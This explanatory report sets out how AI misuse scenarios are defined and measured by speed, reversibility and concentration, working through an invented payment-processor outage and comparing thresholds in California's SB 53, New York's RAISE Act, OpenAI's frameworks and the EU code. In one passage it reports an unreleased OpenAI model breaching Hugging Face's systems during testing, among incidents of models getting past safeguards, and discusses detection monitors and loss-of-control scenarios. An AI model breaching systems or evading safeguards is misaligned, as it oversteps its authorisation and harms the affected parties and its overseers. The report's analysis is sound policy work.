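# How catastrophic AI misuse scenarios are specified and tested by speed, reversibility and concentration

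## What a misuse scenario is and what counts as a catastrophe

An AI misuse scenario describes how people could deliberately use an AI system to cause serious harm. It states who the attackers are and what the AI can do for them, then follows a sequence of events to a harm that its writer has defined. AI companies write these scenarios to decide which of a model's abilities to test before release. Legislators put shortened versions of them into law, and researchers use them to argue about which dangers deserve the most attention. Much of that argument concerns three properties of the harm. Speed is how soon the harm becomes catastrophic, compared with the time people need to respond. Reversibility is how fully, how soon and with how much effort and money people can stop the harm and restore the earlier state. Concentration is how few attackers, events, places or people account for the harm.

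In an invented example, five attackers use an AI system to help them take a country's largest payment processor offline (the company that passes card payments between shops and banks). The outage causes losses of $100 million a day. If a loss of $1 billion counts as a catastrophe, the outage becomes one after ten days. All the numbers are illustrative, and a real outage would probably cost more on some days than on others.

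### Scenarios, forecasts, threat models and risk estimates

Someone can describe the payment outage without claiming that it is likely. A forecast adds a probability, such as a 2 percent chance (illustrative) that a processor of this size stays down for ten days at some point before the end of 2028. The forecast event can happen without the scenario, for example if a botched software update keeps the company offline for a fortnight with no attacker or AI involved.

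A threat model is more general than a scenario. It describes a mechanism by which harm could arise, which in the payment example is something like "AI does skilled work that small groups could not previously hire people to do, so small groups can attack well-defended companies". The same mechanism would apply to an attack on a hospital network or a port. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the term for AI risks in general because "threat" implies a hostile actor and some AI risks have none. Chin instead maps pathways from a hazard (a potential source of harm) through an event to a consequence. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. In the payment example, the hazard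 would be a model that is good at cyberattacks, the event would be the shutdown, and the consequence would be the losses.

A risk estimate quantifies both the likelihood and the size of the harm. For example, if a scenario had a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of $1 billion, the expected loss would be $5 million a year.

Developers separate scenarios from estimates of their probability and severity, at least in their published documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets AI laws, places scenarios and threat models under risk identification, and estimates of probability and severity under the analysis that follows. OpenAI makes such estimates for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It describes its approach to harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, as still at an early stage, so the company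 can list a risk before it has a settled way to quantify it.

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* similarly separates each scenario's story, which Martin calls speculative, from two scores from 1 to 10, one for how likely the scenario is and one for how likely it is to end in existential catastrophe. Martin acknowledges that the scores are based on intuition. Keeping them separate from the story is still good practice, because detail makes a story more convincing, while each extra step can only lower the probability that the whole story happens.

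### Misuse, accident and loss of control

For testing purposes, misuse is harm that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause, while an accident is harm that nobody intended. Loss of control, as OpenAI defines it in the governance framework, stems from the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The breach belongs with a run of incidents in which models got past safeguards during testing. Although it looks like a cyberattack from the victim's side, it was not misuse, because no human attacker set out to harm Hugging Face. It is still relevant to misuse because it shows something about what such models can do.

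Some writers use "misuse" more broadly. Martin counts any catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions rather than by an AI working against its operators. This includes wars, as well as stories in which companies rush unreliable AI into medicine and diplomacy and society slowly breaks down, though nobody wanted it to. The narrower definition excludes these, which is useful in practice because a scenario with an attacker requires assumptions about motive and about how the attacker adapts when defenders respond that an accident scenario doesn't.

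Intent is also separate from autonomy. The outage is misuse whether the five attackers direct the AI at every stage or give it one instruction and go away for a week, because either way they wanted the result and used the AI to get it. American state law treats those two versions very differently, as the thresholds below show.

### Baseline and uplift

Five skilled people might be able to shut down a payment processor without AI. The baseline is the risk, or the attackers' performance, expected without the AI system in question, and uplift is the increase over that baseline. If the attackers' chance of success is 1 percent without AI and 4 percent with it (illustrative figures), the uplift is 3 percentage points, or a fourfold increase. Giving both forms is useful because a fourfold increase in a one-in-a-million chance still leaves the chance very small.

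An AI system can give uplift without raising the chance of success. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, requires the closest tracking only for risks that are "net new", meaning that existing tools without frontier AI, such as those available as of 2021, could not bring about the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost. An AI system that lets five people do what used to take fifty therefore gives uplift even if the fifty succeeded just as often.

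A model's measured uplift depends on the baseline. OpenAI asks whether a model's biological and chemical abilities give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Because that baseline predates the current generation of chatbots, the comparison captures what AI as a whole has added since then, not what the newest model adds to last year's. Suppose attackers' chance of success is 1 percent with 2021 tools, 3 percent with last year's model and 4 percent with the new one. The new model's uplift is 3 points against the 2021 baseline and 1 point against last year's model.

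California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), according to the copy of the law archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The baseline for measuring uplift can therefore change over time. A new textbook can reduce the uplift that counts under the law, but a rival company's chatbot can't, because its information comes from a foundation model.

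### How much harm makes a catastrophe

A catastrophe threshold is the amount of harm, in deaths or money, above which an outcome counts as catastrophic. The thresholds in use differ enormously.

The lowest thresholds come from state law. Under SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. Legislators negotiated that wording. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft puts the threshold at more than 100 people and counts damage to "rights in money or property". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a version that covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law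 covers only a single incident, so it leaves out harm that builds up over many separate attacks.

New York then adopted California's definition. Its governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the state's own term with California's "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds that a fall in the value of equity does not count as loss of property, so a drop in a company's share price alone would not qualify as a catastrophe.

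OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its governance framework, published in May 2026, closely follows the state laws (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's definition includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion of property damages or losses, from a single incident. Because its casualty threshold counts only deaths, an attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet California's threshold but not this one. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets a much higher bar for "severe harm", requiring thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The company acknowledges the mismatch, and treats the governance framework as its answer to legal requirements and the Preparedness Framework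 as its own view of the most serious risks.

The higher bar may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was on the way. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. That threshold concerns whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model can cross it without anyone being harmed, and attackers can cause a $1 billion loss with a model well below it.

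Researchers often use an even higher threshold. Chin's examples of catastrophic harm are "several million fatalities" and severe disruption of the global social and political order. Martin looks at outcomes at least as bad as human extinction.

The table shows whether the payment outage meets each threshold on its eleventh day, when losses stand at $1.1 billion and nobody has died. In this scenario, the five attackers direct the AI throughout.

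| Threshold | People | Money | The outage on day 11 (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Passes on amount if the losses count as property; fails because humans direct the attack |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Same, without lost equity value | Same |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damages or losses | Passes on amount |
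| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | Fails: about half a percent of $200 billion |
| Chin | Several million dead | None given | Fails |
| Martin | At least as bad as extinction | None given | Fails |

The California result depends on how much the attackers supervise the AI and on what counts as property. SB 53 applies its numerical thresholds to three kinds of conduct by a model: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft or extortion "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or evading the control of its developer or user. Five people steering an AI through a cyberattack seem to provide meaningful human oversight, however bad their purpose. On that reading, the outage could run for a year without meeting the definition, but if they gave one instruction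 and walked away, it might meet it on day 11. It is also unclear how much of the $100 million a day is "property". The law covers intangible property, but a shop's lost sales don't fit easily into that category, and the drafters dropped a phrase about rights in money that might have settled the point.

The Preparedness Framework's threshold is hard to reach because it is so large. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times California's in people and 200 times in money, so the increase is greater for a purely financial attack than for a lethal one. At $100 million a day, losses would take 2,000 days, about five and a half years, to reach $200 billion.

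Few cyberattack scenarios reach the top of the severity scale. One of Martin's stories, "Cascading Collapse", is a much larger version of the payment outage. Hackers backed by a rogue state attack a country's financial services, the damage spreads through connected AI systems, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money. Martin still rates the severity of this type of scenario as only moderate to low, because it has no obvious path to existential catastrophe. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a problem profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, takes the same view of cyberattacks on their own, but adds that they could lead to something worse, for example by triggering the release of nuclear weapons. That is a different scenario, with more steps and assumptions, each of which needs its own justification.

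People who disagree about whether AI-assisted cyberattacks are a catastrophic risk may disagree only about what counts as a catastrophe. It helps to check first whether they mean $1 billion in damage or the end of civilisation.

### What a testable scenario has to state

"AI could help criminals bring down the financial system" is too vague to test because no observation could count against it. A testable version must specify the actor, the starting capability, the steps, the time limit, and the harm, including its speed, reversibility and concentration.

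For the payment outage, the actor is a group of five. The starting capability covers both what the AI can do and what the five could do without it, because measuring uplift requires both. The steps can stay general. The attackers get into the processor's systems, stop payments, and keep them stopped while engineers try to restore service. The harm is a loss of more than $1 billion, with a rule for which losses count. Purchases that customers only put off until the following week probably should not count. The time limit is a date by which the attack has to happen, such as the end of 2028 (again illustrative), because without a deadline the scenario could never be said to have failed to happen.

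The scenario's speed is ten days from shutdown to threshold, which needs to be compared with an estimate of how long the engineers need. Its reversibility depends on when payments resume, what the repair costs and how much of the lost money is recovered. Concentration needs several entries because the outage involves five attackers, one event and one company, while the losses may fall on millions of people. Recording these details makes the result clear if the processor's engineers undo the attack on the third day, after $300 million in losses. In that case, the attackers completed the early steps but failed at the step needed to reach $1 billion in losses.

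## How speed and reversibility are defined and measured

The payment outage takes ten days to cause $1 billion in losses. That is plenty of time if the processor's engineers can restore service in three days, but far too little if they need three weeks. Reversibility is complicated too, because restoring payments does not bring back the shops that went bankrupt during the outage.

### Where the two criteria come from

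Risk researchers used speed and reversibility as criteria long before anyone applied them to AI. In *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002), Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn proposed judging risks by probability, extent of damage and further criteria, including delay effect (the time between the initial event and the damage), persistency (how long the damage lasts) and reversibility (whether people can restore the earlier situation). They named their classes of risk after figures from Greek mythology. The Pandora class covers widespread, persistent and irreversible damage, such as that from long-lived pollutants. The Cassandra class covers harm that is likely and large but arrives so late that people tend not to take it seriously. Climate change is the standard example.

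So Klinke and Renn treat a long delay as a cause for concern, whereas AI rules mostly address short delays. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which AI companies can follow to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists "high velocity" among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models). A high-velocity risk can materialise rapidly, "potentially outpacing mitigations". Another characteristic, "difficult or impossible to reverse", combines persistency with reversibility and covers lasting changes that are permanent or that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to remedy. A risk can be systemic without either characteristic, but companies consider both when identifying risks, along with others such as "asymmetric impact", which concerns how few actors or events can set off the harm.

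OpenAI's test is stricter. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI gives a capability its closest tracking only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the framework's high bar for "severe harm".
4. Net new: the outcome depends on frontier AI.
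5. "Instantaneous or irremediable".

Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement currently meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI says it drew the criteria partly from a similar framework by Meta, so their resemblance to Klinke and Renn's may be a coincidence. OpenAI also has to use the EU's terms, because its governance framework is also its public summary of how it follows the EU code.

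The five criteria may not last much longer, because OpenAI is rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company's models have been approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says the company is working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk. It is unclear whether this is the same project as the rewrite. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, lists updated rules for model behaviour in October but no new Preparedness Framework by November 9, so the April 2025 criteria still seem to apply.

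### What the "or" does

OpenAI's fifth criterion covers outcomes whose severe harms either "are immediately felt" or are inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy them. Severe harm that builds up over decades therefore qualifies if nobody can remedy it, and so does immediate severe harm that people can fully repair.

For example, suppose attackers shut down every payment network in a large country and cause $300 billion in losses within a week. This meets the criterion even if engineers then restore everything. A fraud campaign that costs the same amount over fifteen years does not meet it if banks could stop the campaign and repair the damage. If the criterion said "and" instead of "or", the payment attack would not meet it either.

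The second half of the criterion matters for AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research, because the acceleration need not harm anyone on the day it begins. OpenAI describes the danger as a hard-to-track acceleration in capabilities and calls it "potentially irremediable".

OpenAI's definition sets no numerical threshold for speed or reversibility. "Immediately" could mean minutes or weeks, and what counts as "feasible" depends on who is trying and how much they will spend. The definition also measures speed only from when the outcome happens. If a group spends two years preparing an attack that kills thousands of people in a day, the harm is instantaneous in OpenAI's sense, even though the police had two years to catch the group. A scenario should include those two years in its steps, because the harm could be prevented during that time, but measure speed from the triggering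 event.

### The response window

The EU's phrase about outpacing mitigations points to a more useful measure, which compares the harm with the response. The response window, W, is:

W = time to threshold − (time to detect + time to stop)

If W is positive, the responders finish with that much time to spare. If it is negative, they are late by that much.

Detecting an attack can take longer than noticing that something is wrong. Shops find out within minutes that cards don't work, but the processor may need a day to tell an attack from a botched update. Suppose detection takes 1 day and restoration another 6 (all figures here are illustrative). Then W = 10 − (1 + 6) = +3 days, and the seven-day outage costs $700 million. If restoration takes 20 days, W = 10 − (1 + 20) = −11 days, and the 21-day outage costs $2.1 billion.

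W depends heavily on the catastrophe threshold. The outage would take 2,000 days to reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, so W would be +1,979 days even with the slower repair.

An average W can be misleading when the repair time is uncertain. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that restoration takes 6 days and a 30 percent chance that it takes 20. The engineers then either finish three days before the deadline or miss it by eleven. The average W is −1.2 days, which wrongly suggests that they would be slightly late. The chance that W is below zero, 30 percent in this example, is more useful.

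The formula also assumes that the harm continues at its full rate until somebody stops it completely, but real repairs are often gradual. If the engineers restore half of all payments after five days, losses slow to $50 million a day and the threshold moves from day 10 to day 15. If they finish the repair on day 14, the total loss is $950 million, still below the threshold. Scenario writers should therefore recalculate the time to threshold whenever a partial response changes the rate of harm.

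The developer of an AI model can sometimes shorten the time to detection. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced monitoring meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, as Constantin reported. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to computing costs. OpenAI had not been running it on the model that carried out the breach, because the company underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. So a scenario that assumes detection within 30 minutes also assumes that the developer has the monitor switched on and that the attackers use the developer's service, not a copy of a model on their own computers. Detection times from past incidents are a safer basis for a scenario than a company's target.

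### Harm that spreads

The outage costs the same amount every day, but a computer worm or an infectious disease can grow faster the longer it spreads. If the number of cases doubles at regular intervals, then:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ starting number)

Going from 10 cases to 10,000 is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. This takes 30 days if cases double every 3 days, and 60 days if they double every 6. Suppose health authorities need 21 days to detect the outbreak and 14 more to halt it. W is then 30 − 35 = −5 days for the faster outbreak and 60 − 35 = +25 days for the slower one. The table shows the harm done by the time responders stop each outbreak.

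| Scenario (all figures illustrative) | Time to threshold | Detect + stop | W | Harm when stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage, quick repair | 10 days | 1 + 6 days | +3 days | $700 million |
| Outage, slow repair | 10 days | 1 + 20 days | −11 days | $2.1 billion |
| Outbreak, doubling every 3 days | 30 days | 21 + 14 days | −5 days | About 32,500 cases |
| Outbreak, doubling every 6 days | 60 days | 21 + 14 days | +25 days | About 570 cases |

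The faster outbreak ends with 57 times as many cases as the slower one, although its doubling time is only half as long. Each day of delay matters more in the faster outbreak, so earlier detection also helps more. A response five days late lets the faster outbreak grow to more than three times the threshold, while a response eleven days late lets the outage reach about twice its threshold. If the authorities detected the faster outbreak after 14 days instead of 21, W would rise to +2 days and the outbreak would end at about 6,500 cases.

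The choice of threshold makes less difference to the timing. A tenfold increase in the threshold adds 90 days for the outage but only about 10 days for the faster outbreak, where the threshold rises to 100,000 cases, because a tenfold increase in cases takes 3.3 doublings.

These calculations are rough because growth usually slows as people change their behaviour or as the disease runs out of people to infect, and because nobody knows the starting number exactly. Delayed deaths can cause a larger error. Suppose the disease kills 1 percent of those infected, two weeks after infection, and the threshold is 100 deaths. The faster outbreak has infected enough people to cause 100 deaths by day 30, but the hundredth person dies only on about day 44. Measured by deaths so far, W appears to be 44 − 35 = +9 days, which suggests that the authorities have acted in time. But if they halted the outbreak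 on day 35, when about 13 people had died, more than 300 others would still die. The time to threshold should therefore run to the point at which the harm becomes unavoidable, as in the second half of OpenAI's fifth criterion.

### Three questions about reversibility

When people call a harm reversible, they may mean that someone can halt it, that someone can restore what it destroyed, or that it leaves future options open. A harm can be reversible in one of these senses but not in another.

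The payment outage is reversible in most respects. Engineers can halt it, factories can make up some of the lost production, and a year later the country has much the same choices as before. An epidemic is harder to classify because deaths are never reversible, but a society that loses 10,000 people can halt the disease and may recover its economy and institutions within a few years. A permanent dictatorship might kill relatively few people and destroy little property while closing off almost every other future. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) counts such a dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Bales follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

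Restoration can affect whether an outcome counts as a catastrophe. Suppose the 21-day outage costs $2.1 billion, and businesses make up $1.2 billion of that over the following year by working overtime. The lasting loss is $900 million, below the $1 billion threshold. The scenario should specify in advance which figure counts. An insurance payment doesn't reduce either figure, because it only moves the loss from the shops to the insurer.

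The EU code uses different ideas of reversibility in different places. Its characteristic "difficult or impossible to reverse" is mainly about restoration, since it refers to the effort, resources and time needed to remedy a lasting change. Companies that sign the code have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. These deadlines seem to depend on how much further harm a quick response could prevent, because a death is less reversible than a damaged power grid but has a later deadline.

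These deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved, so the time it takes to find out adds to the delay. If the developer of the attackers' AI learned this on the first day of the payment outage, and the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, its report would be due on day 6, one day before engineers finish repairs in the quick-repair version. The AI Office's code also treats an incident as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, including measures to rectify the harm "if possible", so an incident that killed people can still count as resolved.

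### Persistence

The Loss of Control Playbook (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, rates scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity covers how many people are affected and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, as distinct from undoing it. The report compares interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway through its fall.

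Persistence has two parts in their scheme: the difficulty of preventing the AI system from taking further unintended actions that cause harm, and the difficulty of interrupting the harmful process it has already started. The scheme is for loss of control, but it adapts easily to misuse if the attackers and their AI take the place of the uncontrolled system. Both parts matter in the payment outage. Suppose the engineers restore service after seven days without removing the attackers, who shut it down again for another five. The losses reach $1.2 billion, and the apparent response window of +3 days was too optimistic. The time to stop an attack therefore has to include the time needed to shut the attackers out.

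The playbook sorts scenarios into three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm that is relatively easy to contain, "Bounded Loss of Control" great damage that is hard to contain, and "Strict Loss of Control" harm that is maximally severe and permanent, such as extinction. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to plot.

The measurement is weaker than the definition. Stix and colleagues use economic impact as a stand-in for persistence, on the grounds that events that take longer to stop tend to cost more. They cite evidence on blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. But they also use economic impact as a stand-in for severity, and they put the same estimate on both axes. The score on each axis is:

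100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

On this scale, the seven-day outage scores 60 and the 21-day outage scores 63, although the second takes three times as long to stop. The line between Deviation and Bounded Loss of Control is at 62, which corresponds to $1.4 billion. An attack that destroyed $50 billion of property in an hour and then ended by itself would score 73 for persistence, even though there would be nothing left to stop. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect stand-in and that severity and persistence are not always equivalent, but they consider the two close enough for the 12 scenarios on their graph. For a misuse scenario, directly estimating the time needed to stop it would be better, since that number is needed for the response window anyway.

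### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

Criteria that favour speed could lead people to prepare for the wrong catastrophes. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes, caused by an overwhelming event, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until it cannot withstand another shock.

Bales develops a related model, the polycrisis, which rests on three claims: that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will interact so that the total is much greater than the sum of its parts, and that the result will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. The harms include misuse, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, as well as accidents, unemployment and growing inequality, which can occur without anyone intending them. Bales assumes that change remains slow enough for people to follow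 and that no single actor dominates the world at the start.

In this model, harms interact mainly because some reduce society's ability to deal with others. Inequality can lead to unrest that weakens the state, and repeated emergencies use up people and money. Bales gives the example of Covid, which at its peaks left British health services with little spare capacity. Wealthy people may be protected from the damage and see little reason to act, and disinformation can make it harder for a society to agree on what is wrong.

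These harms shorten the response window for everything else by lengthening the time needed to detect and stop it. Suppose earlier crises have drawn away so many engineers that the quick repair of the payment processor takes 12 days instead of 6. W falls from +3 days to 10 − (1 + 12) = −3 days, and the outage becomes a catastrophe although the attack hasn't changed. A list of scenarios that covers each harm separately would leave out this effect.

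Bales argues only that a polycrisis is plausible. The paper deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong, setting aside the possibilities that AI will help defenders more than attackers and that one dramatic accident will lead to regulation that prevents other harms. It gives no probability for the polycrisis, and it would be hard to judge from the paper alone how much attention the danger deserves compared with a sudden attack.

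OpenAI's fifth criterion also may not exclude a polycrisis. The "or" in the criterion means that an irremediable outcome is enough, and the final outcome of a polycrisis is irremediable by definition. The other criteria are a bigger obstacle. OpenAI assesses one area of capability at a time, but a test that closely tracked the potential for a polycrisis would have to cover many capabilities and the state of society. The separate harms in a polycrisis may also each look too small, or too easy to remedy, to qualify. The EU code, by contrast, has a characteristic called "compounding or cascading" for risks that trigger other risks or chain reactions.

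Persuasion may be an example of a slow harm that OpenAI's criteria screened out. OpenAI removed it from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the criteria, but did not specify which criterion it failed in the explanation quoted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi. The blogger accepts that society as a whole has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argues that OpenAI should still track it. The earlier framework had a critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests, and it is hard to see why that would be a minor concern.

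Screening for urgency is different from ranking by importance. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes its criteria as a way to identify capabilities that the company should prioritise preparing for in advance. OpenAI handles persuasion by other means, including restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. Its treatment of nuclear and radiological weapons supports this reading. OpenAI places them among its research categories, which cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria, though it presumably doesn't consider nuclear weapons unimportant or slow.

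This is a fair defence of having a screen, but "immediately felt" is a poor test of urgency. Suppose, for illustration, that a disinformation campaign would take eight years to destroy public trust in a country's elections, that researchers would need four years to recognise the damage, and that stopping and repairing it would take another six. The harm is slow and remediable, the only combination that OpenAI's fifth criterion excludes. But W is 8 − (4 + 6) = −2 years, so a government that waited for clear evidence before acting would be too late.

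## How concentration is defined and measured

Whether the payment outage counts as concentrated depends on what one measures. Documents on AI risk use "concentration" in at least four senses: a few attackers are enough to cause the harm, most of the harm comes in one event, the harm falls on few people or places, or few people have access to the AI capability. Concentration of power is different because it is itself a kind of harm rather than a description of how another harm comes about.

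### Attackers, events, victims and access

The meaning of concentration that concerns attackers is the closest to the EU code's "asymmetric impact". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers large-scale risks, defines this as a small number of actors or events being able to trigger a risk whose impact is out of proportion to that number. Because a small number of either is enough, the definition could presumably cover a lone fraudster who has an AI make a million scam calls, even though the calls are a million events.

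A simple measure of concentration is the number of attackers needed to cause a given amount of harm. If five people using AI cause a $1 billion loss, the measure is 5 attackers per billion dollars. If the same attack would take fifty people without AI, the baseline is 50 per billion, and AI has made the attack ten times more asymmetric. (All figures for invented scenarios in this section are illustrative.)

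That calculation counts only the attackers who succeed. If a group of five has a 4 percent chance of success, it takes an average of 25 groups, or 125 people, to produce one success. At the 1 percent chance they had without AI, it would take 100 groups, or 500 people. The larger numbers matter to the police, who have that many people to catch, while the processor's engineers care more that a group of five can succeed.

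Concentration also depends on who counts as one actor, since an intelligence agency with 3,000 staff could count as one or 3,000. A scenario can address this by describing its attackers' resources, as the European Commission does for one type of attacker. The Commission's "non-state external threats" are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation.

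The natural measure of concentration across events is the largest event's share of the total harm. This share is 100 percent for a single ten-day outage and 10 percent for ten equally harmful one-day outages. The total has to be reported with the share, because the share is also 100 percent when the only event is a stolen wallet.

Concentration among victims is the worst-hit group or region's share of the harm divided by its share of the population. A region with 10 percent of the people and 40 percent of the losses bears four times its even share. The result depends on how the area is divided, since losses that look evenly spread across ten regions can look very uneven across five hundred towns. The writer should therefore choose the units before doing the calculation.

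*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for governments to work out which abilities they need in an AI crisis. One axis along which its scenarios vary is how concentrated "the deployment or access of the capability" is. Concentration in this sense is measured by the number of actors with access. Deployment and access can differ, since a company can run a model only in its own data centres and still sell access to 100 million people. Access to a model also doesn't guarantee access to the capability. If safeguards reliably block help with cyberattacks, most users don't have the capability that the payment scenario requires, but anyone who steals a copy and removes the safeguards does.

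The table applies the four measures to attacks on a country with ten regions of equal population, so an even share for each region is 10 percent.

| Scenario (all figures illustrative) | Attackers | Largest event's share of harm | Worst-hit region's share of harm | Actors with access to the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ten-day payment outage | 5 | 100% | 14% | 2 million |
| Ten one-day outages | 5 | 10% | 14% | 2 million |
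| Release of a contagious pathogen | 3 | 100% | 12% | 400 |
| Attack on one city's power supply | 60 | 100% | 97% | 2 |

The pathogen needs the fewest attackers, but its harm is the most evenly spread. The attack on the power supply takes twenty times as many attackers and hurts almost nobody outside one region. Either could rank first for "concentration", depending on which column is used. The pathogen's 100 percent also depends on treating the release as the event. If every local outbreak counted separately, the largest might account for only a few percent of the harm.

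### What a "single incident" rule does

Suppose the five attackers shut down ten companies for a day each instead of keeping one processor offline for ten days. If each outage costs $100 million, the total is still $1 billion, but each incident reaches only a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, which applies to harm "arising from a single incident". A hundred such attacks would cost $10 billion in total, but no incident would be any closer to the threshold.

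The law's definitions, as archived by AGORA, don't explain what an incident is. This matters even for attacks on one company. Suppose the attackers shut the processor down again after the seven-day repair, bringing the total loss to $1.2 billion. That loss meets the law's dollar threshold if the two shutdowns count as one incident, but not if they count as separate incidents of $700 million and $500 million.

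SB 53 could reasonably be read as counting some linked attacks together. For cyberattacks, it refers to a model "engaging in conduct" without meaningful human oversight. If attackers give one instruction and the AI then attacks ten companies, the whole campaign might be a single piece of conduct. But a court could take the removal of "scheme, or course of conduct" from the bill as a sign that legislators meant to exclude campaigns.

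California's previous attempt at an AI safety law, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), was more explicit. The bill, which never became law, would have covered at least $500 million of damage from "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. The outages would reach that figure at the fifth company, if payment companies count as critical infrastructure. They probably would, because the bill included systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state's economic security. The bill would also have covered attacks directed by humans, as long as the model gave precise instructions. *Guide to SB 1047*, by thezvi, summarises the test as damage from "related incidents". But the bill's definitions did not settle how closely related the attacks had to be, so lawyers might have disputed whether the outages were a "series".

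New York moved towards the narrower rule with its March 2026 amendment, which added the single-incident wording, according to Cooley. The original act covered damages of at least $1 billion from certain kinds of model conduct.

OpenAI's governance framework also uses the phrase "a single incident", but only after the word "including", so other severe harms can count too. Its examples for cyberattack risk tiers include coordinated campaigns against several organisations in the lowest tier and the ability to increase the volume of existing attacks in the middle one. OpenAI can therefore treat a model as more dangerous because it makes campaigns easier, even if no single attack would cause $1 billion in losses.

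### The case for and against the rule

A single-incident rule is much easier to apply. Adding up the ten outages requires showing that the same people carried them out, and attackers rarely identify themselves. They may also switch between models from three developers, so that no developer sees more than four of the attacks. The developers would also need loss figures from companies they have no dealings with.

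Reporting duties make this more pressing. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, while New York's law will give them 72 hours. Both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If a running total triggered the duty, the reporting period could start on the day of the eleventh outage, or on the day an accountant revised the estimate for the fourth outage.

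A threshold for total harm could also stop distinguishing between models. If criminals used a popular model for 200,000 frauds of $5,000 each, the losses would total $1 billion. Every widely used model might eventually cross such a threshold, even if it helped with fraud no more than a word processor does. The requirement that a model "materially contribute" to the harm would exclude some of these cases, but someone would have to check them.

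The main argument against the rule is that AI may increase the number of attacks more than the size of the largest one. The European Commission lists "attack scaling" among the ways AI could increase the impact of cyberattacks. A model that makes a hundred $100 million attacks feasible is dangerous, but if each attack is a separate incident, the losses don't count as a catastrophic risk that California's law requires the model's developer to assess.

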